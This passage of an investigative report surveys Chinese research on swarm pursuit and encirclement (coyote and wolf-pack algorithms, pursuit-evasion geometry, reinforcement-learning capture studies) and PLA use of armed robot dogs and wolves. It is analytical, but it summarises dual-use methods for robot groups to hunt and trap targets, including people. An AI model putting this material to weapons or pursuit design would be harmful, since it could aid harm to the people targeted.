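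The hybrid also sorted seven datasets into groups, including one of 178 wines and one of 150 iris flowers. It ranked first of six methods on five of the datasets, and the original coyote algorithm ranked last on all seven. Grouping munitions is a different task because energy and radio range matter, but the results suggest why the naval engineers would have wanted a hybrid instead of the 2018 algorithm.

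Of the known Chinese coyote studies, the naval paper comes closest to the Journal's description. It concerns cooperation among unmanned systems, its improvements are theoretical, and its authors work for the military. It is unknown whether Chin had read it.

### No coyotes on the ground

The Chinese word for coyote is 郊狼. No known Chinese paper or patent uses a coyote method, under that name, for a ground vehicle, a robot dog or the pursuit of a target. One may still exist, because the PLA can keep research secret and a patent's title may mention only "swarm intelligence" even if the patent uses a coyote method.

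A coyote planner for a ground robot would be fairly easy to make, because the same algorithm could search for a route along the ground if its user changed how it scores routes to include slopes and obstacles. Chen and Meng cite earlier Chinese work that used particle swarms to plan paths for a mobile robot.

Chinese military researchers study pursuit by ground vehicles. Xu, Guo and colleagues at the Army Military Transportation University in Tianjin reviewed the field in *无人车集群协同围捕发展现状分析* (2024).

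### How two rules make a wolf pack

Muro, Escobedo and colleagues (2011) showed in *Wolf-pack (Canis lupus) hunting strategies emerge from simple rules in computational simulations* that wolves need not plan how they surround large prey. Each simulated wolf followed two rules. It moved toward the prey until it reached a minimum safe distance, and once close enough, it moved away from the other wolves near that distance. With these rules alone, the simulated wolves tracked, chased and encircled the prey.

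The first rule brings the wolves to about the same distance r from the prey, so they stand roughly on a circle. The second rule pushes neighbours apart, and since they can't get closer to the prey and have no reason to move farther away, they spread out around the circle. If the prey stands still and the wolves push each other apart equally, n wolves end up 360/n degrees apart, and the straight-line distance between neighbours is 2r sin(180°/n). Five wolves that keep 10 metres from an elk would stand 72 degrees and nearly 12 metres apart. Two wolves would stand on opposite sides of it, and an observer might think one had driven the elk toward the other.

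The simulated wolves have no leader and send no signals. Each needs only the positions of the prey and the nearby wolves, so robots that followed the same rules could work without radio links. The simulation shows that these two rules are enough to produce the pattern, but not that real wolves follow them. It also assumes that every wolf can see the prey, which is often the hardest condition for a machine to meet.

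### Beihang's wolves

Duan Haibin's group at Beihang cited this model as the first reference in *Unmanned aerial systems coordinate target allocation based on wolf behaviors* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2019). The other references include a study of which prey European wolves select, a robot system that imitates wolves hunting elk, and research on munitions that search a wide area for targets. Duan and colleagues adapted the way wolves choose prey to decide which drone goes to which target. They acknowledge four grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, the same civilian fund that supported the Henan hybrid.

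Two years later, researchers at Beihang and Peng Cheng Laboratory extended the idea to a large swarm with many tasks, in *仿灰狼合作捕食行为的无人机集群动态任务分配* (2021). They modelled the social ranks and cooperative hunting of a grey-wolf pack, then used the model to divide tasks among groups of drones as conditions change. Sending every drone to the nearest task can leave some tasks with too many drones and others with none. In simulations with different numbers of drone groups and tasks, the wolf method balanced resources better and was more effective. Here too, the model is used to assign tasks and doesn't require the drones to fly in a wolf-like pattern.

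*仿狼群狩猎空间交互机制的无人机集群合围控制* (Zhang, Duan and Fan, 2022) is the closest Chinese match to actual pack hunting. It addresses a problem that Muro and colleagues left out, in which some of the drones cannot see the target, either because of interference or because the target is beyond the range of their sensors.

Artificial potentials, a standard way to hold a swarm together, act like springs between the drones, pulling them together when they drift too far apart and pushing them away when they come too close. Zhang and his co-authors turn data on where wolves position themselves during a hunt into a probability distribution, which they use to adjust the strength of the pulls and pushes. The model also has levels, so a drone with a poor view can depend more on one with a reliable view. A second component, called an observer, estimates the target's position for drones that can't measure it themselves.

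When one drone sees the target and its neighbour does not, the first drone passes along an estimate so that the neighbour can take its place on the far side of the target. Without that estimate, the neighbour would only keep its distance from other drones and could leave a gap in the circle. In the researchers' simulations, this method made the formation more stable and reduced the sensing each aircraft needed.

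The wolves in the 2011 model surround their prey without a hierarchy. Zhang and his co-authors have a good engineering reason to add one, because some of their drones can sense more than others. That reason would hold whether or not real wolves hunt by rank.

Duan and Zhang Daifeng, the first author of that study, are also among the twelve inventors of a patent filing, CN110069076A. In *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster air combat method based on wolf roundup behavior*, Huo, Yu and colleagues apply encirclement directly to air combat. Their software sets up the engagement and calculates how threatening the situation is. It then uses a procedure called "wolf situation learning" to decide how the drones should connect with one another around the enemy. It converts this structure into a formation that resembles wolves rounding up prey, steers the drones into position and issues the commands. The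 inventors claim that the method reduces the risk to the attacking swarm, keeps the formation stable and is highly likely to damage the target.

The drones in this filing close in around an enemy aircraft much as wolves close in around prey. The A at the end of the filing's number marks it as a published application, not a granted patent. The summary of the method includes no test results.

None of these four works is about ground robots. Duan had studied how to coordinate aircraft with ground vehicles by 2011, in a paper that the 2019 article cites. Its title mentions no animal and suggests that the work used receding horizon control, in which a computer plans a short way ahead, carries out the first part of the plan and then plans again.

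### Wolves as search methods

In much of the other Chinese "wolf" research, as in the coyote algorithm, the wolves are candidate answers. In *Multi-population parallel wolf pack algorithm for task assignment of UAV swarm*, Lu, Ma and Wang (2021), also at Beihang, tried to speed up an existing wolf-pack algorithm by splitting the wolves into smaller populations that search at the same time. The algorithm outputs a list of tasks for drones.

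Engineers at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an have applied wolf models to at least two problems. *不确定环境下多无人机察打一体任务规划方法* (张, 李 and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for planning missions in which several drones find and strike several targets on an uncertain battlefield. It combines an improved grey wolf optimizer with Dubins paths, the shortest routes for a vehicle that moves only forward and has a minimum turning radius. The Dubins paths turn the optimizer's rough sequence of targets into a route that a fixed-wing aircraft, which can't stop and pivot, could fly. One co-author works at an institute of Hongdu, a state-owned aircraft manufacturer.

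In the second case, *一种基于狼群算法的集群通信自组织拓扑方法* (李, 吴 and colleagues, 2025) uses a wolf-pack algorithm to find the best chain of radio links through a drone swarm. The method replaces ordinary distance with an "equivalent distance" that reflects both the drones' positions and the state of their radio equipment, so a message might travel through a more distant drone because the nearer one is overloaded. The researchers ran physical tests as well as simulations, which is unusual among the studies here, but the tests concerned communication, not pursuit.

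The patent filing *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster collaborative ground strike method* uses an improved wolf-pack algorithm to coordinate aerial drones attacking ground targets. The algorithm divides work among drones that can attack, drones that can only assess the damage, and drones that can do both.

Some of this research comes from institutions outside the defence universities. *Attacking Strategy of Multiple Unmanned Surface Vehicles with Improved GWO Algorithm* (Wu, Pu and Xie, 2020), from Shanghai University, applies the grey wolf optimizer to attacks by unmanned boats under the control of drones. *Railway Multi UAV Collaborative Encirclement Strategy Based on Grey Wolf Optimization* (Peng, Tian and Wang, 2025) presents a way for several drones to surround a target near a railway. Peng and Tian work at Zhengzhou Police University, and Wang at Henan University of Science and Technology.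 Police drones surrounding an intruder and military drones surrounding an enemy need much of the same mathematics, so it is not possible to tell from the method alone who will use it.

### What the institutional ties prove

A PLA affiliation is the most direct link to the military. The naval paper shows that PLA engineers worked on a coyote algorithm and applied it to weapons, but not that the navy has put the algorithm in a munition or plans to. Military academies teach and publish as well as develop weapons, and Wu and colleagues published their method in an English-language journal that anyone can buy.

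Beihang, the Beijing Institute of Technology and Northwestern Polytechnical University belong to the Seven Sons of National Defense, and military research is routine there. At the Beijing Institute of Technology, for example, Wei, Gong and colleagues developed a controller that keeps a vehicle's weapon aimed while the vehicle drives over uneven ground (*Tracking and Aiming Adaptive Control for Unmanned Combat Ground Vehicle*, 2022). The controller corrects its aim through reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. A grant for preliminary weapons research paid for the study. Zhang, Li and colleagues at the same university calculate how a munition's approach and moment of detonation affect the damage to a target vehicle's engine and drive system (*Optimization Method for the Attack Trajectory of Loitering Munitions*).

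These examples make it plausible that someone at the Beijing Institute of Technology would pass a useful route planner on to a weapons project, but they aren't evidence that anyone did so with Chen and Meng's. Their paper lists no weapons grant, and a drone that delivers medicine in the mountains also needs a route. The university's overall military ties can't show the purpose of a particular master's student's algorithm.

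A weapons grant is stronger evidence of military interest in a particular study, because somebody in the defence system chose to pay for it. Grants from the National Natural Science Foundation are much weaker evidence, because the foundation supported both Duan's work on target allocation and the Henan team's work on sorting wines and irises. Funding from the secure-communications laboratory in Chengdu, which helped to pay for the Northwestern Polytechnical radio study, falls in between, because both the armed forces and many civilian users need secure radio.

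University research could also reach weapons through manufacturers. Fan, who co-wrote Beihang's encirclement study, works for the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, the state-owned company that builds most of the country's military aircraft. His involvement suggests that the company is interested in the problem and could use the results. An aircraft order or a flight test would be much better evidence that it has used them.

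Civilian universities make it hard to sort the research by institution. Henan Normal University has published a coyote hybrid with no stated military purpose, and a naval academy has published one that looks nearly the same. Shanghai University, which is not one of the Seven Sons, has published a method for attacking with boats. A search for military uses that covered only the Seven Sons and the PLA's academies would therefore miss some, and counting everything those institutions publish would wrongly include some civilian work.

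## How can a group of ground robots chase and surround a target?

The fullest Chinese military account of pursuit on the ground is a 2024 review by Xu and colleagues from the PLA's Army Military Transportation University. It discusses ways for a group of UGVs to find, follow and surround a target, and names enemy tactical vehicles and scattered personnel as targets the group could strike or intercept. Xu and colleagues say an army would want such a group because vehicles are getting cheaper, radio networks are improving, and robots can take risks in place of soldiers. The review compares published methods and doesn't describe a system that the PLA has built.

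### Search, tracking and encirclement

Xu and colleagues divide a pursuit into three phases. Suppose four UGVs are looking for a truck among farm buildings. In the search phase, they spread out to cover the area as quickly as possible. When one detects the truck, it sends the position to the others and the group switches to tracking. All four then drive toward the truck and try to predict where it will go. Once they are near it, they switch to encirclement and take up positions around it.

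The group can also skip a phase or go back. If the vehicles find the truck already among them, they go straight from search to encirclement. If it breaks out and they can still locate it, they return to tracking. If they lose it, they have to search again. Xu and colleagues argue that methods which treat the whole pursuit as a single task are easier to program but catch the target less often. They report no experiment of their own comparing the two approaches.

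The difficulty depends mostly on the target, which the review sorts into three grades. The easiest is a fixed target, such as a damaged vehicle, which the group only has to find and drive to. A second-grade target moves but doesn't evade, because the pursuers can detect it and it can't detect them. A third-grade target detects the pursuers and tries to get away, so the pursuers have to keep revising their predictions. A soldier on foot who noticed the robots would go from the second grade to the third.

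A pursuit can succeed in three ways. The vehicles can pin the target against an obstacle, so that it has to stop. They can space themselves evenly around it and leave it no room to move. Or they can keep circling it, so that it can still move but can't leave the ring. Pinning may take fewer vehicles than the other two, since the obstacle blocks some of the target's escape routes.

All three end states trap the target only if it can't pass between two pursuers. That may be true of a truck surrounded by other trucks, but a person could step between two small robots a metre apart unless they were armed or could block the way.

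### Why numbers help

In a simple example, a pursuer starts at 0 metres on a line and a target starts at 30 metres, and the pursuer moves twice as fast as the target. If the target runs straight at the pursuer, they meet at 20 metres. If it runs directly away, the pursuer catches it at 60 metres. If the target can run in any direction, the points that both would reach at the same moment form a circle with a radius of 20 metres, centred at 40 metres. The target can reach only the points inside this circle before the pursuer does.

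Mathematicians call this an Apollonius circle. For a starting distance d and a speed ratio k, its centre lies d/(k² − 1) beyond the target and its radius is kd/(k² − 1). With d = 30 metres and k = 2, the centre is 10 metres beyond the target and the radius is 20 metres.

The circle covers about 1,257 square metres. If a second pursuer, as fast as the first, starts at 60 metres, its circle also has a radius of 20 metres but is centred at 20 metres. The target can beat both pursuers only to points where the circles overlap. This lens-shaped area covers about 491 square metres, 61% less than the first circle. The longest straight run the target can make before a pursuer catches it falls from 30 metres to about 17.

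The second pursuer's position determines whether it helps. If it started 30 metres behind the first, its circle would contain the first pursuer's circle, so it would not reduce the area open to the target. *Apollonius Allocation Algorithm for Heterogeneous Pursuers to Capture Multiple Evaders*, a 2020 paper, presents an algorithm that sorts pursuers into active ones, which restrict the target, and redundant ones, which don't. It updates the sorting as the pursuers and targets move.

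Even when pursuers are well placed, each extra one does less to shrink the area the target can reach before meeting them. Three pursuers spaced evenly around the target, each 30 metres away, would leave it about 381 square metres, and four would leave it about 349. An unbroken ring of pursuers at that distance would still leave it 314, because the target could run 10 metres in any direction before meeting one.

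These figures assume open ground, constant speeds, instant turns and full information, meaning that every vehicle always has the positions of all the others. They also assume that a pursuer must reach the target's exact position to capture it. If the pursuer only has to come within a certain distance, the boundary changes from a circle to an egg-shaped curve called a Cartesian oval, which appears in *Value of Multi-pursuer Single-evader Pursuit-evasion Game with Terminal Cost of Evader's Position* (2025).

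The circle describes straight runs, so it was long unclear whether a target could get out of it by changing direction. *One Apollonius Circle is Enough for Many Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Dorothy, Maity and colleagues, 2021) settled the question for a single faster pursuer on ground without obstacles. It gives a pursuit strategy that guarantees a capture inside the original circle, or as close to its edge as the pursuer likes, whatever the target does.

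Pursuers can sometimes benefit from working as a group without communicating. *Pursuit Winning Strategies for Reach-Avoid Games with Polygonal Obstacles* (2024) proves that if no obstacle impedes any pursuer, each can follow its own strategy and the group will catch the target inside the overlap of their slightly enlarged circles. Adding another pursuer that meets the same condition never increases this area or the capture time, and may reduce them. This would be useful under radio jamming, though each robot would still have to detect the target for itself.

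When the target is faster than its pursuers, the number needed to surround it depends on how much faster it is. On open ground, a slower pursuer can cut off the target only if the target runs within a certain angle of the direction to that pursuer. The sine of this angle is the pursuer's speed divided by the target's. If the target is twice as fast, the angle is 30 degrees on either side, so each pursuer blocks 60 degrees and a full ring takes at least six pursuers. If the target is 1.6 times as fast, a ring takes at least five. Walls and obstacles can reduce these numbers, as can pursuers that are able to capture the target from a distance.

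### Four families of method

Geometry shows which positions are good, but a robot also needs a procedure for reaching them. Xu and colleagues sort the published procedures into those based on conventional formation rules, game theory, probabilistic estimates and machine learning.

Formation rules set each vehicle's place in the group. In the leader-follower method, one vehicle navigates and the rest keep a set distance and direction from it. This is easy to manage, but the group may stop working if the leader breaks down. In the virtual-structure method, engineers treat the formation as a rigid frame, and each vehicle follows its own point on it. This takes little computing, but a rigid formation has trouble getting around obstacles unless engineers let it change shape.

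In behaviour-based methods, each vehicle has several aims, such as approaching the target, keeping its place and avoiding a wall, and its software takes a weighted average of the movements needed for each. If the target is straight ahead and avoiding a wall means turning left, the vehicle moves diagonally. Xu and colleagues list one such method that can deal with a target faster than its pursuers if someone marks out a limited area beforehand.

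Game theory treats the target as an opponent that will choose its best reply. *Multiple Pursuer Multiple Evader Differential Games* (Garcia, Casbeer and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to defending a border. In one example, two pursuers try to catch two attackers as far from the border as they can. The better of the two possible pairings results in captures at a combined distance of 10.7 units from the border, compared with 8.3 for the other. Once the pairs are set, each pursuer and attacker has a best direction, and an attacker that takes any other only makes its position worse.

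Garcia and colleagues obtain exact formulas, so calculating the directions takes almost no computing, even for large groups. They can do this because they assume that the pursuers are faster than the attackers, the ground is open, and information is perfect. Most games with many players and obstacles have no such formula, so a computer has to search through possible positions, and the number of positions grows very quickly with each added vehicle. Garcia and colleagues work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Air Force Institute of Technology, so this branch of mathematics is not specific to China.

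Probabilistic methods deal with cases where the pursuers may not be able to locate the target, which game theory often leaves out. The robots' software keeps a map of where the target might be and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule after each search. Suppose a target is equally likely to be in any of four buildings, and a robot that searches the right building finds it 80% of the time. If the robot searches the first building and finds nothing, the probability that the target is there falls from 25% to about 6%, and the probability for each of the others rises to about 31%. The group should search another building next, but it can't rule out the first. If the target is moving, the software also has to spread the probability out over time. These methods help most with the search phase and don't by themselves determine how the vehicles should surround the target.

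In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the newest family of methods, engineers run thousands of simulated chases and give the software points for good results instead of writing rules of pursuit. They often train the agents together, with access to one another's data, and afterwards each agent acts on what its own sensors detect. The method can find tactics nobody programmed, and it handles situations too complicated for exact formulas. The drawback is that the agents learn tactics suited to their training conditions, which may not work in others. Xu and colleagues list methods that work only for a single target, need a separate network for every target, or perform worse as the group grows.

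Every family of methods needs a way to decide which vehicle goes where. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) compare the usual procedures in *Multi-robot Cooperative Hunting*, a Chinese survey that names military reconnaissance among the uses. The simplest is the greedy procedure, which repeatedly pairs the closest remaining vehicle and position. Suppose vehicles at 0 and 3 metres on a line have to fill positions at 2 and 5 metres. The vehicle at 3 takes the position at 2, and the other has to drive 5 metres while the ring stays open. If they swap positions, each drives 2 metres.

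The Hungarian algorithm, a method from the 1950s, always finds the assignment with the lowest total distance. Zhou and colleagues consider it efficient but poorly suited to very large groups, and it gives each vehicle exactly one position. In an auction, the vehicles bid for positions, so they don't need a central computer, but they may bid using different information.

### A learning study with three pursuers

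In *A collaborative siege method of multiple unmanned vehicles based on reinforcement learning*, Su, Pu and colleagues (2024) trained three simulated UGVs to surround a fourth. The pursuers succeeded only if each was between 0.232 and 0.3 metres from the target, the angles between neighbouring pursuers, measured at the target, were between 110 and 130 degrees, and the target was inside the triangle they formed. Anything closer than 0.232 metres counted as a collision. This corresponds to the second of the army review's end states.

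The software receives 16 measurements, including the distances between the vehicles, the angles between them and the directions they face. It uses these to set the speed and turning rate of all three pursuers. This is closer to central control of three vehicles than to a group of independent robots, although the researchers describe the method as multi-agent.

Su and colleagues started from Soft Actor-Critic, a standard learning algorithm. One neural network, the actor, chooses the movements, and others, the critics, estimate how many points those movements will earn in the long run. The algorithm also rewards variety, so that the actor keeps trying new movements instead of settling on the first that works. The team added an attention mechanism to the critics so that they give more weight to the measurements that matter most at a given moment, such as the target's position.

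The researchers also changed how the robots earn points. Each pursuer earns points for reaching the right distance from the target. The group earns points for keeping even angles and a bonus of 30 for completing the ring. The penalty is 10 points for a collision or for straying more than 2 metres from the target, and a small deduction at every step discourages delay. The printed distance formula gives a pursuer more points as it moves farther away, but the text describes a growing penalty, so the formula probably contains a misprint.

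After 20,000 rounds of training, the researchers compared three methods in 100 tests:

| Method | Success rate | Average distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Traditional" method | 66% | 3.81 m | 20.2 s |
| Standard Soft Actor-Critic | 83% | 3.59 m | 11.7 s |
| Su and colleagues | 92% | 3.28 m | 10.8 s |

The learning methods clearly beat the traditional method here, but the researchers don't specify which traditional method they used, so the 66% is hard to interpret. The nine-point gap between the two learning methods is less certain. If each was tested 100 times, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

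The target was also a fairly weak opponent. It followed a set path toward a destination and took evasive action only when a pursuer came within half a metre. The researchers assume that the pursuers are faster. In the reported starting positions, all three pursuers are within about 0.7 metres of the target and already on different sides of it. The study therefore tests the last part of a pursuit, with no search and hardly any tracking.

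Su and colleagues then ran the trained software on small two-wheeled cars about 12 centimetres long, with an overhead camera measuring their positions. The cars formed a ring in 15.4 seconds, with angles of 118, 118 and 124 degrees. One car ended up about a centimetre outside the 0.3-metre limit, which the researchers attributed to the size of the cars and delays in transmitting data.

### Faster targets and hidden ones

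Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) at Central South University in Changsha, China, have since simulated a harder case in *Generalizable Collaborative Search-and-Capture in Cluttered Environments via Path-Guided MAPPO*. Their three pursuers can detect a target only within 2 metres, so they have to search for it first. Each one pursues the target when it detects it or has a recent position for it, and otherwise explores. The army review recommends similar switching, but with a separate phase for encirclement.

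To keep the pursuers from all exploring the same corner, the software picks unexplored places in clearly different directions and uses the Hungarian algorithm to assign them to the robots. A route planner then finds a way around the obstacles. The learned part of the software drives the robots. During training, it was rewarded for progress along the planned route instead of in a straight line toward the goal, because a straight line may lead into a wall.

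The researchers trained the pursuers on one 10 by 10 metre map and tested them on larger ones. On 15 by 15 metre maps, the pursuers caught the target 98% of the time, compared with 60% for a standard learning method without the route planner or shared exploration. A version that planned in straight lines succeeded 84% of the time. On 20 by 20 metre maps, with a target slightly faster than the pursuers, the success rate fell to 54%, compared with 42% for the standard method.

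The most informative comparison was with a system that used the same exploration and route planning but followed fixed rules for driving. It caught the target 96% of the time on the medium maps and 42% on the large ones. Learned driving added only two percentage points on the medium maps, where conventional planning accounted for nearly all the success, but twelve on the large ones. Ying and colleagues take this as a sign that the pursuers had learned to cut off escape routes together, since three slower vehicles can't catch the target just by following it. That is plausible, but they also attribute most of the rule-based pursuers' successes to lucky starting positions, which must have helped their own pursuers to some extent too.

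In *AMBUSH*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) solve a different problem, in which the pursuers always have the target's position and a full map, but the target is up to twice as fast as they are. The researchers, four at Peking University and one at the University of Michigan, use obstacles to make up for the pursuers' lack of speed.

The planner first marks the "gates", the open gaps between obstacles or between an obstacle and the outer wall. It sends some pursuers, the attackers, to the middle of gates. Others, the hiders, wait behind corners where the target can't detect them. When all the pursuers are in place, the attackers close in from the open sides and drive the target toward the hiders, which stay still until it comes near. If the target breaks out, the planner assigns new roles and positions.

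The planner has many possible assignments to choose from, and a good one must still work several moves later. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in board-game programs, to simulate possible futures, concentrating on the promising ones. A neural network, trained beforehand on other maps, ranks the options so that the planner can simulate fewer of them, but the planner still bases its decision on the search.

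In simulation, three pursuers moving at 1 metre per second chased a target moving at 1.6. On open ground, a ring of pursuers would need at least five members to catch a target that fast by touching it. Among obstacles, with a capture distance of 0.4 metres, the three caught it in all five trials in each of three arenas. A competing method based on reinforcement learning also succeeded in every trial in the first two arenas, but in only one of five in the third, which was new to both methods. An analytical method, which switches between surrounding the target and chasing it directly, succeeded in all five trials in the first arena, two in the second and one in the third. A geometric method never succeeded, even in the simplest arena, so it was probably a poor match for the task.

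Five trials are a small sample, since a method that works only 55% of the time would still succeed in all five about one time in twenty. The pattern across many settings is better evidence than any single score, and Chen and colleagues report full success with teams of two to five pursuers. The average time fell from 15.7 seconds with two pursuers to 10.4 with four. A fifth pursuer reduced it only to 10.1 and sometimes had nothing to do, much as one would expect from the circles. Letting pursuers make a capture from farther away helped more than adding pursuers or making them faster.

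Targets steered by people escaped much more often than programmed ones. When people had only the target's own limited view, the pursuers caught it in 60% of trials. When people could see the whole arena, the pursuers caught it 40% of the time if it moved at 1.2 times their speed, 20% at 1.6 times and never at twice their speed. Hiding works only if the target doesn't know where the pursuers are, and an enemy with a small drone overhead would have much the same view as the players who saw the whole arena.

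The researchers also tested the planner on wheeled robots in a 5-by-5-metre arena, where 20 cameras tracked them. The pursuers moved at 0.1 metres per second, far slower than walking pace. They caught a self-driving target in 14.7 seconds and one steered by a person with a limited view in 12.9 seconds. When the person steering could see the whole arena, the target evaded the pursuers for a full minute.

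A central computer does the planning, which takes much longer as the group grows. With 12 obstacles, working out the possible assignments took about 29 seconds for three pursuers and almost 14 minutes for seven. The computer can do this in advance if it has a map, but the current method would suit a small team in a familiar place better than a swarm on a battlefield. Chen and colleagues list a version without a central computer as future work. They suggest using the method to guard urban perimeters, stop poachers and intercept drones.

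Other researchers study cases where the pursuers have only partial information and the target evades them as well as possible. *R2PS* (2025), partly funded by the National Natural Science Foundation of China, looks for strategies that work in that worst case and are fast enough for real-time use.

The capture rates in these studies can't be compared directly because each study defines capture differently. Su and colleagues require the pursuers to form an even ring around the target. Chen and colleagues require only one pursuer within 0.4 metres with a clear line of sight, and Ying and colleagues require only one within 0.8 metres. A robot within 0.8 metres of a running soldier has not necessarily stopped the soldier, though it may be close enough to use a weapon.

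The best recent methods also combine approaches from more than one of the army review's four families. Ying's group uses learning with a route planner and an assignment algorithm, and Chen's uses geometry, a search through possible games, and a neural network. Xu and colleagues had named such mixed methods as a promising direction.

### Where animals come in

Xu and colleagues introduce the vehicle swarm as an idea borrowed from nature, citing flocks of birds, schools of fish, ant colonies and wolf packs, but not coyotes. In their view, swarm research copies the structure of a group and the way its members interact, whereas traditional AI tried to copy the individual.

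Methods inspired by animals appear most often in the search phase and in the assignment of positions. One method in the review helps vehicles explore by using several kinds of artificial pheromone, modeled on the scent trails of ants. Zhou and colleagues list particle swarm optimization as one way to assign pursuers to positions, and describe it as fast and simple but prone to settling too early on a mediocre answer. Each "particle" is a possible assignment. The coyote algorithm could be used for the same task.

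Zhou and colleagues devote a table to "biologically inspired" neural networks, which are inspired by the nervous system rather than by hunting. These networks divide a map into cells that affect their neighbours as connected nerve cells do. A robot can use the resulting pattern of activity to find its way to a target and around obstacles.

Animal behaviour can also shape what a robot learns. *Bionic Behavior Modeling Method for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarms* describes three ways to do this for drones. In the first, engineers keep an animal model such as Boids and use learning only to adjust its settings, like how strongly neighbours attract or repel each other. In the second, they reward drones for animal-like behaviour and let the rules emerge, which makes the swarm more adaptable but its decisions harder to explain. In the third, software assigns changing roles to groups of drones, and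 learning takes place at several levels. The review describes wolf hunting as a four-stage collaboration that helps to divide up tasks. Engineers could apply all three approaches to ground vehicles, since none depends on flight.

Pursuit geometry, Bayes' rule and the points that Su and colleagues award don't depend on animal behavior. Their three cars end up about 120 degrees apart because the researchers included that angle in the definition of success. Three simulated wolves following the two rules in the wolf-pack model would also end up about 120 degrees apart. Su and colleagues describe methods based on animals as robust, but hard to adapt and lacking in generality.

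Chen and colleagues took the idea of an ambush from animals. They point out that weaker species often hunt stronger ones in groups, and that biologists have observed ambush and encirclement in several species. Their planner, which they didn't fit to data on any predator, finds hiding places from the corners of obstacles and chooses among them by simulating the chase.

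## Which robot dogs does the Chinese military use, and who controls them?

Most of the pursuers in the studies above existed only in simulation, and the real ones were small wheeled robots. The ground robots that the PLA shows in public usually walk on four legs. Some are commercial robot dogs, many of them made by the Hangzhou company Unitree, and others are robot wolves from the state arms industry. When Chinese television or officers have described how an armed one is controlled, they have said that a person steers it or must approve its fire. Some makers claim that their machines are more autonomous, but video alone rarely shows whether this is true.

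### Rifle-carrying dogs in 2024

Robot dogs with rifles became international news in May 2024, when the PLA took two models to Golden Dragon, its annual exercise with Cambodia's armed forces. The defence publisher Janes gives their weights as about 15 and 50 kilograms. The heavier one carried an automatic rifle on its back. The lighter one operates for two to four hours and sends live video to command posts. It can also walk backwards, crouch and jump, according to Global Times' *PLA's robot dogs demonstrate capabilities at China-Cambodia joint drills* (2024).

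The Washington Times (2024) reported that in one drill, soldiers blew open a door and a robot dog went in and fired at targets representing terrorists. In CCTV+'s *Cambodia-China/Military Exercise/Robot Dog* (2024), a state television report, a soldier named Chen Wei described the robot as a new team member that could take over scouting, identifying the enemy and striking the target. Taken literally, this means the robot identifies enemies itself, but it could also mean that a soldier does so from a safe distance through the robot's camera.

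According to the captions in the Chinese broadcast, as translated by MEMRI, an American organisation that translates foreign media, the 15-kilogram dog plans routes and avoids obstacles by itself, whereas the dog with the rifle advanced "under the control of an operator". Some American coverage omitted this distinction. Shane (2024), in *Chinese military's rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress*, wrote that the 110-pound dog with the rifle could perform many tasks autonomously. His article was about an amendment in which the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon to assess the threat from such robots.

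Both machines appear to be Unitree products. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and security risks, recognised Unitree's B1 model in the footage from Cambodia. Martina, who investigated Unitree for Reuters in 2026, also describes the robot that fired the rifle on state television as a modified B1. Martina reports that Unitree's smaller Go2 has appeared alongside Chinese troops. The Go2 weighs about 15 kilograms, which matches the lighter dog.

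### The robot wolves

At the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, Chinese industry demonstrated robot wolves and promoted them as a pack. *China's War Wolves* (Singleton, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) cites a headline from the show in which a Chinese newspaper promised bee swarms overhead, wolf packs on the ground and shark schools in the water. The animal names in the headline mostly indicate where the machines operate. According to Seledtsov (2026) in the Russian state newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, one wolf in a pack might scout, another carry a weapon, a third bring supplies and a fourth distract the enemy, while all of them share sensor data. Human squads also divide labour, and none of this requires a model of how wolves hunt.

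Singleton and his co-authors work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that wants tighter restrictions on Chinese robotics companies. They collected the wolves' published specifications from Chinese-language media. A wolf runs for nearly two hours, has a range of about 10 kilometres and carries about 20 kilograms, enough for a light weapon, explosives or supplies. It climbs stairs and still works after half an hour under water. It navigates with cameras and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a Huawei processor combines the data.

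If the range means the distance a wolf can walk, 10 kilometres in two hours is an average of 5 kilometres per hour, or human walking pace. A wolf can presumably go faster for short stretches, but these figures are better suited to accompanying infantry than to chasing people. The P60, a military vehicle that the state-owned arms company Norinco unveiled in February 2025, is a faster ground robot. It can carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres per hour, according to Reuters.

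China South Industries Group's robot wolves took part in the Beijing parade of September 2025. Singleton and colleagues concluded from television pictures that some of the new platforms there carried LiDAR, but they acknowledge that they judged only by what was visible. A parade gives little idea of how well such machines work or who controls them.

### Exercises in 2025

Training footage is more informative. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* (Younten, 2026) uses Chinese state media and military social media accounts to list exercises in the PLA's Western Theatre Command, which faces India. In January 2025, troops in Xinjiang used robot dogs to carry supplies past a road cut by simulated sabotage. Younten puts the load at 25 to 40 kilograms and describes the robots as similar to Unitree's B1, though his table lists the Go2. The 15-kilogram Go2 is unlikely to carry 40 kilograms,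 so the robots carrying the heavier loads were probably similar to the B1.

That March, a unit in southern Xinjiang used both kinds of robot in one drill. The wolves carried assault rifles, and the Go2s scouted and carried loads. In July, scouts took a robot dog to 5,300 metres above sea level, and a brigade of the 76th Group Army practised an attack with wolves, drones, tanks and infantry fighting vehicles. In December, soldiers in Tibet used robot dogs above 4,300 metres to scout, clear mines, fire weapons and deliver medical supplies.

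Younten's table is good evidence that some troops in each of four large formations have trained with robot dogs, but it doesn't show how many robots they have or whether ordinary units keep them. It has nine entries, one of which is a media report about plans, and it includes the 77th Group Army because of a single brigade's drill in February 2026. Younten concludes more broadly that the robots have become standing doctrine throughout the theatre, though he warns that nobody can independently verify his Chinese sources.

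On the other side of the country, wolves with rifles and rocket launchers led a practice beach assault in October 2025 that Younten describes as aimed at Taiwan. Chinese commentary calls one of the wolves' formations "three-three". According to Singleton and colleagues, two wolves advance and a third stays in reserve. They move ahead of the infantry to draw fire and open a way, so the formation has little in common with the rings of pursuers in the encirclement studies. Three soldiers with remote controls could probably maintain it. In other training footage, some robots carry explosives to clear trenches and barriers, and others bring ammunition to soldiers under fire.

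### Demonstrations in 2026

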